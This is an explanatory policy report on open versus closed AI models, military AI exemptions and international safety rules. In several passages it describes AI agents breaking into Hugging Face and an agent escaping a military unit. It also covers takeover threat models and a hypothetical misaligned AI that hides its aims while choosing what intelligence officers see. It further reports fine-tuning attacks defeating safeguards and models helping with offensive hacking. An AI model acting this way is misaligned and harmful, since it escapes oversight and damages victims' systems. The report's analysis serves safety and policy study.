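For each open model, Raschka counts the days between the release of its weights and the earlier release of the first public closed model that scored at least as high on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December, 29 days after Kimi K3.1 Pro's release, the lag had grown to 93 days because the published model had not changed.

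The lag is therefore smallest on the day a model's weights are released, and it grows until the next release. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out on 27 July. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 100 days later, when K3 was about 195 days behind. Someone who always used Moonshot's latest open model would have been between two and six and a half months behind, depending on the day.

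Epoch AI averages the gap over several months instead. AISI tested hacking specifically, using 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. The main network exercise, a 32-step attack on a company, would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Source | What it compares | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability on the day of release | Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days, Kimi K3 95, DeepSeek-R1 130, Amazon Ergo 175 |
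| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, averaged since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete, from METR's data | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Combined score on hacking tests | 6 to 7 months |

The hacking lags are probably longer because open developers have concentrated on coding and office work, which customers pay for. AISI also found a longer lag on the simulated attacks than on the short tasks. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old model on the short tasks, but on the network exercise, which requires sustained planning, it matched only a model nearly seven months old.

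It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's estimate fell from 6–10 months for open models released between January and September 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Over a similar period, Epoch AI's general estimate rose from 3 months to 4. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that the gap moves in cycles, widening when a leading company finds a new method and narrowing as others work out what it did. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open models took half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. But catching up with the model that started an era is easier than catching up with the current leader. In 2025, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open models still had not matched OpenAI's o1 after 11 months on one unusual set of machine-learning problems.

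A large jump at the frontier can also make an older estimate of how far open models lag misleading. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest gains in hacking ability it had ever measured, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 had matched only models from before that jump, so AISI warned that GLM-5.2's result did not predict when open models would make the same jump.

All these estimates leave out unreleased closed models, so Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* probably understates the gap. AISI's tests are slightly biased toward overstating it, because AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the open models.

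Average scores can also hide occasional successes. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 just before Moonshot published the weights. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Yet K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. At that rate, an attacker who tried 20 similar networks would have an 88% chance of breaking into at least one. Real networks would be harder to attack, since the simulated one had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

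An open model that is six months behind can still be the best hacking tool a criminal can get. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards for the test, which ordinary customers cannot do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

### Absolute danger and relative advantage

Whether a lag of a few months protects anyone depends on the kind of danger. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe two effects of better chips and algorithms making training cheaper. More developers can afford to reach any given level of ability (the access effect), and each developer can reach a higher level with the same money (the performance effect).

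Suppose efficiency triples every year. A developer with a yearly training budget $B$ can then do the equivalent of

$$E(t) = B \times 3^t$$

dollars' worth of today's training after $t$ years. If a dangerous capability takes $300 million of training today, a developer with $3 million reaches it after

$$\frac{\ln(300/3)}{\ln 3} \approx 4.2 \text{ years}$$

By then, a leader that still spends $300 million can do training that would cost $30 billion today. It keeps its hundredfold advantage, but the smaller developer has still crossed the threshold.

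Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the biggest spenders will usually discover dangerous capabilities first, and that governments should use the time before these spread to prepare defences or slow the process. Open publication makes that time much shorter. In the example, people who can't afford to train a model no longer have to wait 4.2 years for training to become cheap enough, but only the few months it currently takes the best open developer to catch up and publish.

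Having the best AI gives little protection against a danger that arises once any AI reaches a fixed level of ability. If a certain level lets a novice make a known pathogen, the pathogen is just as deadly when someone else has a better AI. The better AI helps only if its owners have already used it to develop vaccines or improve screening. A laggard's $s$, the chance that its failure is enough for a global catastrophe, could therefore jump when its AI reaches that level, however far ahead the leaders are.

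The danger from hacking depends more on how attackers' models compare with defenders', since defenders with a stronger model can find and repair flaws before attackers discover them. But those repairs can also help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The weaker model did not have to discover the flaws, because the fixes showed where to look. A lead in finding flaws therefore protects people only if updates reach them quickly.

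People disagree about whether an AI's ability to take over would depend on its strength relative to other AIs or on reaching an absolute level of capability. If a rogue AI has to defeat other AIs, a system from a lagging developer or country may have little chance. MIRI treats superintelligence as an absolute threshold. If that is right, open publication matters a great deal, because each published model gives more people a starting point for trying to build superintelligence.

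### How much an open developer can correct

A developer can fix an open-weight model only before publishing it. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at hacking. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company attributed this ability to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both before the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

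It then gave each model the source code of programs with recently disclosed flaws, plus a short hint, and allowed three attempts to take control.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Finding and exploiting flaws draws on the same skills as writing and repairing software, so a developer probably can't remove much of this ability without making the model worse at coding.

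Filtering seems to work better against narrower knowledge. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. They also resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, far more than earlier safeguards could withstand. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information in its prompt, so a search tool could undo much of the benefit. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models tested, and a larger model may be able to work out more of the missing information.

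Other researchers have tried to make safeguards resist tampering. In 2024, Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues simulated fine-tuning attacks and trained the model to withstand them. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues soon found that small changes to an attack, such as shuffling its training examples, could defeat such defences. A developer that relies on such a safeguard has to anticipate every later attack, because it can't fix copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

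Moonshot's restraint also shows how little one open developer can achieve alone. Someone who wants the strongest open hacking tool can choose DeepSeek's model, which scored higher on Moonshot's own test. The restraint still has some value, since without it K3.1 Pro would have been the stronger tool.

According to Maier, Moonshot does not want open models to push the absolute limit of hacking ability, and says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This standard is relative, so if closed models keep improving, an open developer can follow it and still publish a more dangerous model every few months. Limiting absolute danger would require setting a level of ability that no open release may exceed until defences are ready.

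Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which developers open a model further only after tests give credible evidence that they can control its risks. They note that one company can now publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. American policy has a similar gap, because the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models' hacking ability does not yet cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

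Governments could instead regulate the companies that build products on open models. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* describes a game-theoretic model of one general-purpose developer and one company that adapts its AI. A weak safety requirement for the adapting company alone can make the product less safe than no requirement, because the developer cuts its safety effort by more than the adapting company adds. Well-chosen requirements for both can improve safety. A criminal who downloads the weights will ignore either rule, so the original developer matters most for preventing misuse.

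### The June restrictions and Kimi K3

Two events in the summer of 2026 showed the difference between open and closed models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone the same day.

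According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the order came after Amazon researchers used Fable 5 to obtain information about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method was narrow and had revealed only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after the company added safeguards, and that access returned on 1 July.

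Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). The launch is weak evidence that American restrictions gave a Chinese rival an opening, because the controls had already ended when K3 appeared and Moonshot could hardly have trained such a large model from scratch in the five weeks after the order. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* argues more plausibly that, in the long run, countries that see Washington cut off a model have more reason to build their own or look for less restrictive suppliers.

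The American government could get a closed model withdrawn within hours over a weakness its developer considered minor. UK AISI and CAISI reported on 23 July that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent offensive hacking, and Moonshot published the weights four days later as planned. K3 was much less capable than the best American models, so its release may well have been the smaller risk. But once the weights were public, no government could have recalled them.

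### The case for publishing weights

Supporters of open models value the same permanence. Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, who all lost access in one evening because of one government's decision. A hospital or foreign ministry that runs an open model on its own computers does not face that danger. AISI, which is blunt about the risks, also lists benefits. Users can keep their data private and adapt the model to their own work, and no provider can change it without their consent.

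Some of the best examples of the benefits of open AI involve models far from the frontier. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on a phone with no signal. These are good reasons not to restrict open AI in general, but they do little to justify publishing the most capable models.

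Wider scrutiny is a better argument for releasing weights openly. Some safety research, including part of AISI's work, requires access to the weights, and outsiders can test an open model without the developer's permission. But outsiders still can't see everything. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

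Open models also help defenders. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can then stop millions more. Moonshot similarly says that maintainers of old software that rarely gets a security review can use an open model to check it. Henry Papadatos of the safety organization SaferAI thinks Delangue overstates the benefit. He points out that a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. The Firefox result supports his view, at least for organizations that are slow to update.

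A temporary delay before publication, which Toner supports, would preserve most of these benefits, because a researcher or a small business loses little by getting a model six months later. The delay would mainly hurt defenders who can't get access to the best closed models, so it would work best if developers gave hospitals, software maintainers and similar organizations early access. It would also have to apply to every leading developer of open models, since a delay by Moonshot alone would only send users to DeepSeek or Z.ai.

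## Military and intelligence AI programs outside civilian rules

Civilian AI laws generally exempt defence and national security. A rule that made Moonshot or DeepSeek wait before publishing a model, for example, would not stop the Chinese military from using the model in the meantime. How much this matters depends on whether militaries and intelligence agencies build frontier systems themselves or buy them from companies that the laws already cover.

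### What the laws exempt

The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as defence ministries. One reason for it is that an EU treaty article leaves national security to the member states, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, which reproduces the Act's official reasoning.

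The word "exclusively" keeps the exemption fairly narrow. A company that sells one model to both the public and an army must still follow the Act in its civilian business, and Modulos' *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, a compliance vendor's guide, confirms that dual-use AI stays in scope. But a system that a contractor builds only for an army is exempt. Spying is harder to classify because exempt national security work is difficult to separate in practice from public security work, which the Act covers. The exemption may also conflict with earlier EU case law, according to Verfassungsblog, which raises both problems, so a court could still narrow it.

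The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024), a human rights treaty also open to countries outside Europe, goes further. Matters of national defence "do not fall within the scope" of the treaty, which the European Commission (2025) attributes to the Council's founding statute, which keeps it out of defence. For national security, a country that joins "shall not be required to apply" the treaty, on the understanding that it still respects international law and its own democratic institutions. This exemption covers any activity "related to" national security and omits the word "exclusively", which the EU uses in its own exemption. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) notes that the exemption applies no matter who carries out the activity.

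The convention also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption is not specifically military, but a secret laboratory could easily use it.

California's frontier law works differently because its duties fall on the developer. It has no general exemption for companies that supply the military, but its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity by the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. New York's amended law follows California's closely. Neither state could do much about a model that the Pentagon trained for itself, since states generally can't regulate federal agencies.

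| Law | Commercial model that an army also uses | Model built only for an army |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covers the civilian business, not the military use | Exempt |
| Council of Europe convention | Covers civilian use, not defence | Exempt |
| California's frontier law | Covers the developer, but not risks from lawful federal activity | Covers a private developer, but not a federal agency |

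### The rules armies set for themselves

The best-known military rule is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons. The 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them, although the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in an urgent case. The directive does not apply to autonomous cyber tools, so it would not cover an AI agent like those that broke into Hugging Face, even if the military had built the agent to attack networks.

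President Biden issued a framework for national security AI in October 2024. It barred agencies from using AI to replace the human steps in a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and required them to assess other high-impact uses for risk. But a later president can change the framework without Congress because it was an executive policy.

The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has since moved toward accepting fewer restrictions from suppliers. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told it to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion. Under such a contract, a supplier can't forbid a lawful use. Where Congress has passed no specific law, the remaining limits are often the department's own policies, which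 it can rewrite.

Britain's Ministry of Defence published a comparable internal rulebook, JSP 936, in November 2024. It makes named senior people responsible for AI risks and requires them to consider those risks throughout a system's life. China has stated its position mostly through diplomacy. In a 2021 paper for a United Nations weapons conference, it called for military AI to remain under human control. It doesn't appear to have published detailed internal rules like the American and British ones.

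Compliance checks are also mostly internal. American inspectors general can investigate, and Congress has required annual reports on the approval of lethal autonomous weapons. British parliamentary committees can question ministers but see only some of the secret material. China has no independent public inspector of its armed forces. None of these arrangements lets another country inspect the programs, and they focus on how soldiers use AI. An inspector could find that a weapon meets every requirement for human judgment without learning whether the model it uses seeks power in unintended ways.

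### Leaders, laggards or customers

Public evidence suggests that militaries are mainly customers. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. At their maximum, the four contracts together would equal about 8% of what Anthropic alone spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is enough to adapt existing models and build tools around them, but far too little to compete at the frontier.

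Known government computers point the same way. El Capitan, which the United States uses for classified nuclear weapons work, has about 45,000 AI-capable processors, each roughly comparable to an H100. This is about 7% of what SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five big American developers, had at the end of 2025. At MIRI's optimistic rate, El Capitan could still complete a training run of $10^{26}$ operations, California's threshold, in about 26 days:

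$$\frac{10^{26}}{45{,}000 \times 10^{15}} \approx 2.2 \times 10^6 \text{ seconds}$$

A government laboratory could probably train a large model if it gave up its other work for a month. Staying near the frontier would be much harder because of all the experiments that requires.

AI companies bring their models to classified networks. Microsoft put GPT-4 on a cloud for top-secret work in May 2024, about 14 months after its public release. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security customers that refuse less often when handling classified material. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy set a target of getting new models within 30 days of their public release. Military users could soon have models close to the public frontier without training any themselves.

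The South China Morning Post reported that the US military used AI more extensively in the Iran war than in any earlier war. The software company Palantir made one of the systems, Maven, which analyses data from many sources and recommends possible operations.

Chinese forces also seem to use commercial AI models. Reuters found in 2025 that Chinese military procurement documents often mentioned DeepSeek, and a state-owned arms maker displayed a vehicle that used the company's models. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, the military can run the models without the company's help or knowledge.

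Public evidence can't rule out a secret frontier program. A project using hundreds of thousands of chips would be hard to hide from chip suppliers and satellites, but a government might not need to build its own. It could rent part of a commercial data centre, steal another country's model or take over a domestic developer, so a military could go from buying AI to leading its development very quickly. American law lets a president require companies to give defence orders priority, though it is unclear how far this would extend to an unreleased AI model.

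Even militaries that buy AI rather than develop it may be more dangerous than the technical level of their systems suggests. The chance that a failure by an actor behind the frontier could cause a global catastrophe depends partly on what its systems can access. A model a year behind the frontier might do little harm in an office but a great deal in a network that controls weapons.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

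If militaries depend on commercial developers, correcting the developers should also partly correct the military systems. A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested whether this holds for limits on how AI is used.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny recounts from the court's opinion that Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic refused. In early March, Hegseth designated the company's technology a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic products within 180 days.

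Courts have disagreed about whether Hegseth could do this. He had issued two designations under different laws. In August, federal judge Rita Lin struck down one, calling it "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). Lin also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order barring military contractors from any business with the company. But on 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

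On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes at length, the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree. The court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

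Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not make its limits binding on the military. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) emphasized that Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Within days of Anthropic's refusal, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the department's classified network. OpenAI said the agreement included its own principles on domestic surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. The Pentagon may therefore not have obtained everything it wanted, but Anthropic could not decide what OpenAI would accept.

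Supplier limits follow the weakest-link rule, since an agency needs only one capable supplier to agree. If four companies have good enough models and each has an independent 80% chance of refusing a particular use, the chance that all four refuse is only about 41%. Open-weight models further reduce the chance of blocking that use, because an agency can run them without the developer's approval.

Refusing was also expensive for Anthropic, which says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article written by lawyers after the September ruling, advised military contractors to consider whether to drop the company's products entirely. Another company that wants to set similar limits now knows it might face similar losses.

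However, the dispute was about what the military may do with a working model, and correction also includes fixing a model that doesn't work as intended. The Pentagon has much less reason to resist such fixes, because a commander gains nothing from a model that disobeys orders. If a developer removes a dangerous tendency in training, the military version will probably benefit too, though it may do so later because classified copies need separate approval and updates. Further training for military use could also weaken the fix by accident.

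Stopping a system is more contentious. The appeals court majority took seriously the Pentagon's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. The fear is reasonable, because soldiers could die if a model they relied on stopped working. But a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw may need to shut the model down at once, and on a classified network the customer may be the only one able to do so. Correcting commercial developers can therefore give militaries safer models to start from, but it can't ensure that anyone monitors those models or withdraws them when they go wrong.

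### How secrecy weakens correction

The July break-in became public partly because it had a civilian victim, Hugging Face, with no reason to keep it secret. A similar failure inside a classified network might have no outside witnesses. Officials could repair their own copy without warning the companies, hospitals or foreign governments that use closely related models. If the failure came from a flaw in a shared training method, secrecy would suppress the kind of early warning that people who expect AI risks to be corrected rely on.

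An incident that crosses a border could be worse. If an AI agent escaped from a military hacking unit and spread through another country's power grid, the victim would see a cyberattack coming from a rival's armed forces and might not believe that nobody had ordered it. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Their militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. A warning through such a channel could prevent retaliation, but the government sending it might have to reveal a secret program.

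Secrecy also encourages rivals to expect the worst. In the late 1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. After better satellite photographs arrived, an intelligence estimate in September 1961 put the number of launchers at 10 to 25. By then the fear had helped speed up American missile building. Satellites are less useful for monitoring AI, because they can show the size of a data centre but not how capable the models inside it are. Fudenberg and Koh found that firms show less restraint when they can hide new capabilities, and the same is probably true of armies.

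Governments resist the inspections that would reduce this uncertainty, because an inspector who checks what a military cluster is computing might also learn about codes, targets or weapon designs. Yet a treaty that exempted those clusters would leave an obvious place to hide a forbidden training run. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons and secretly broke it on a large scale. Counting chips and measuring their power use would reveal less, since inspectors wouldn't have to read any data. This would help show whether a military had enough computing power to train a frontier model, but not whether it was running a stolen one.

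### What governments have promised about human control

The United States and China first agreed on human control of nuclear decisions in November 2024. Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). China's official summary included the same point, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. Two months earlier, China had declined to join about 60 countries in a non-binding pledge that included human control of nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*. Either China's position on a specific promise can change fairly quickly, or it may prefer to make such promises directly to Washington.

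US-China talks about AI more generally resumed in 2026. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, describes an agreement in May to start a dialogue between the two governments. The September summit formally established the dialogue, which is to cover both risks and benefits.

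Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He also put it more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This narrower wording would let AI launch a minor operation by itself, and Bessent did not explain which operations count as major.

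The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but the article does not mention military decisions. Neither government has published written terms, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Trump also rejected global regulation of AI at the time of the summit (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026), so an agreement with inspections looks unlikely for now.

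The understanding may still be useful. Both governments have an interest in avoiding a war that a machine starts by mistake, and a public promise makes it somewhat harder for an official to propose removing people from the decision. But human involvement can mean very little. If software recommends 100 targets an hour and one officer must approve them all, that officer has 36 seconds for each.

Keeping a person in the decision chain also does little to correct a misaligned system. Directive 3000.09 and the promises made in Lima and Shenzhen all concern who decides to use force. An AI with hidden aims could comply with all of them while choosing which intelligence an officer sees, writing software for the next weapon or helping to train its successor.

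## Countries that stay outside AI safety rules

Only the United States and China host developers within a year of the frontier. Neither seems to have a national law that makes those developers manage the risk of losing control of an advanced model. The European Union has such a law, but its developers are further behind. So the countries whose participation matters most are largely outside binding national safety rules for now.

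### What binds frontier developers in late 2026

| Place | Binding rules for frontier developers | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Can restrict a model or remove it from the EU market |
| United States, federal | None specific to frontier AI | No general power |
| California, and New York from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | None, but can seek fines |
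| China | Security assessment and registration of public services, mostly about content | Can shut down a public service |
| South Korea | Manage the risks of models trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations | Can order a company to stop a violation |
| United Kingdom | None specific to frontier AI | None |

The EU's duties for makers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model, order changes and have it taken off the market, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), makers of the most advanced models must address several risks, including loss of human control. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block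 market access*. The higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The Commission has few people to do this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates models at 36 staff. That is about one for every 140 technical employees at the top AI companies, based on an estimate by MIRI's treaty drafters. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

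The American government mostly relies on companies' cooperation. A June executive order set up a 30-day review of the models most capable of hacking, but officials cannot block a launch under it, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House finished its testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The government did make Anthropic cut off Fable 5 in June, so it can evidently act against a model without a safety law, but companies then have no published standard to meet.

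Congress may set national AI safety rules. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, would require independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A Senate draft would go further by giving companies a duty of care and letting the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would also override state AI laws, so a weakened version could leave American developers with fewer binding duties than they have today.

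California requires its largest developers to report on the dangers of models they use only internally, like those behind the Hugging Face break-in. This duty would be hard to replace, because the EU's rules mainly apply once a company puts a model on the market, and China's apply to services for the public.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI treat open and closed models alike. Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that the rules concentrated on content, intellectual property and users' rights, and put less emphasis on testing for unexpected behaviour. A Chinese safety framework from September 2025 discusses loss of control, but companies don't have to follow it. South Korea's law took effect in January 2026 and applies to foreign companies with Korean users. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

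Several other countries could host a frontier developer later. France, Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates already have companies that train large models, and much of Google DeepMind's staff works in London. This list will grow as training costs fall. Persuading these governments to adopt rules is probably easier now, before they have a leading AI company of their own to protect.

### How rules cross borders

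A company outside Europe, with no European staff, could train a dangerous model on its own chips and post the weights online for free. Europeans could then download the model.

The EU influences foreign developers mainly through access to its market. The AI Act covers providers anywhere if they offer their AI in Europe, and a company will normally comply if that costs less than losing its European customers. It may even comply worldwide, because training two versions of a model is expensive. This is most likely for fixes made during training, since a company can easily limit a filter or warning label to European users.

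The company in the example has no European revenue to lose. The Commission could order it to withdraw the model and ask websites to remove the files, but it couldn't delete the copies people already had. The Commission would have more influence over a developer that also sells a hosted service in Europe and wants to keep selling it. Even then, that influence would mostly affect the developer's next model. An efficient developer might also fall below the Act's computing threshold, as Moonshot apparently did with Kimi K2.5, although the Commission can designate a smaller model individually.

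Liability has the same weakness. From 9 December 2026, EU rules will let people harmed by defective software claim damages without proving negligence. If the maker is outside Europe, they can often claim against an importer or representative instead. But a company that only posts files online may have neither, and the rules exempt open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Courts will have to decide whether that exemption protects a company that gives away its model weights to attract paying customers. Even where liability applies, no AI developer could pay for the damage from a global catastrophe.

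Chip makers and cloud companies can stop a developer before it has anything to publish. That makes them the most useful source of pressure on the company in the example, unless it already has enough chips of its own not to need foreign ones.

The remaining option is voluntary adoption. Moonshot removed some hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data though no foreign government required it, and customers may insist on safety tests that their own regulators recognise. More than 180 organisations have signed an EU code on transparency, according to Xinhua, but that code is mostly about labelling AI content. Labelling takes developers very little effort, so the number of signatories is poor evidence that companies would accept a rule that delayed their best model.

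### Why a government might refuse

A government might stay outside AI safety rules because it wants an advantage over those who comply, or because it fears that others will cheat. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) traces this distinction to the political scientist Robert Jervis, who in 1978 described arms races both as a prisoner's dilemma and as a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, while in a stag hunt, each would comply if it expected the other to.

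The numbers below are invented payoffs for one government deciding whether to comply with a safety rule.

| Its choice | The other complies | The other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 4 | 0 |
| Refuse, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |
| Refuse, in a stag hunt | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, reassurance is useless, because refusing pays 5 instead of 4 even if the other government is certain to comply. In the stag hunt, let $q$ be the probability that the other government complies. Complying is then better if

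$$4q > 3q + 2(1-q)$$

which means that $q$ must be above two thirds. Inspections could be enough to persuade a nervous government, since they raise $q$. A penalty could also turn the dilemma into a stag hunt. If compliers could impose a cost of 2 on a lone defector, for example by refusing to sell it chips, its payoff would fall from 5 to 3. Earlier treaties used trade penalties for much the same purpose.

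Agreement gets harder if more governments have to comply. Suppose each of the other governments has an independent 90% chance of complying. With one other government, $q$ is 90%, which is above the two-thirds threshold for complying. With five others, $q$, the chance that all of them comply, falls to about 59%, so each government should refuse even though all of them would prefer a world where everyone complied. People who think correcting two countries is enough therefore have a much easier diplomatic problem than people who think it takes six.

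Whether governments are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends largely on what they believe about AI. If they expect a careless race to end with nobody in control, winning is worth little, and they are in a stag hunt. If they see AI mainly as a source of wealth and military power, they are closer to a prisoner's dilemma. Two governments can also be in different games. The country that is ahead may be happy to freeze development, while the one behind suspects that the rule is meant to keep it there. Small countries may have another motive for staying out, since a state that attracts data centres with lax rules keeps the investment while the whole world shares the risk.

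Repeated dealings can rescue cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, as Dasdan notes, if governments are patient enough and can detect and punish cheating. Let $\delta$ be the value a government places on next year relative to this year. If the other side takes $k$ years to discover cheating and then never cooperates again, honesty pays when

$$\delta^k \ge \frac{5-4}{5-2} = \frac{1}{3}$$

If discovery takes one year, $\delta$ must be at least 0.33, and if it takes five, at least 0.80. Secret military programs, which most AI laws don't cover anyway, slow discovery. The argument also assumes a next round. If one successful breach could produce a superintelligence, there might be nobody left to retaliate, which is why MIRI's draft treaty relies heavily on stopping a breach before it succeeds.

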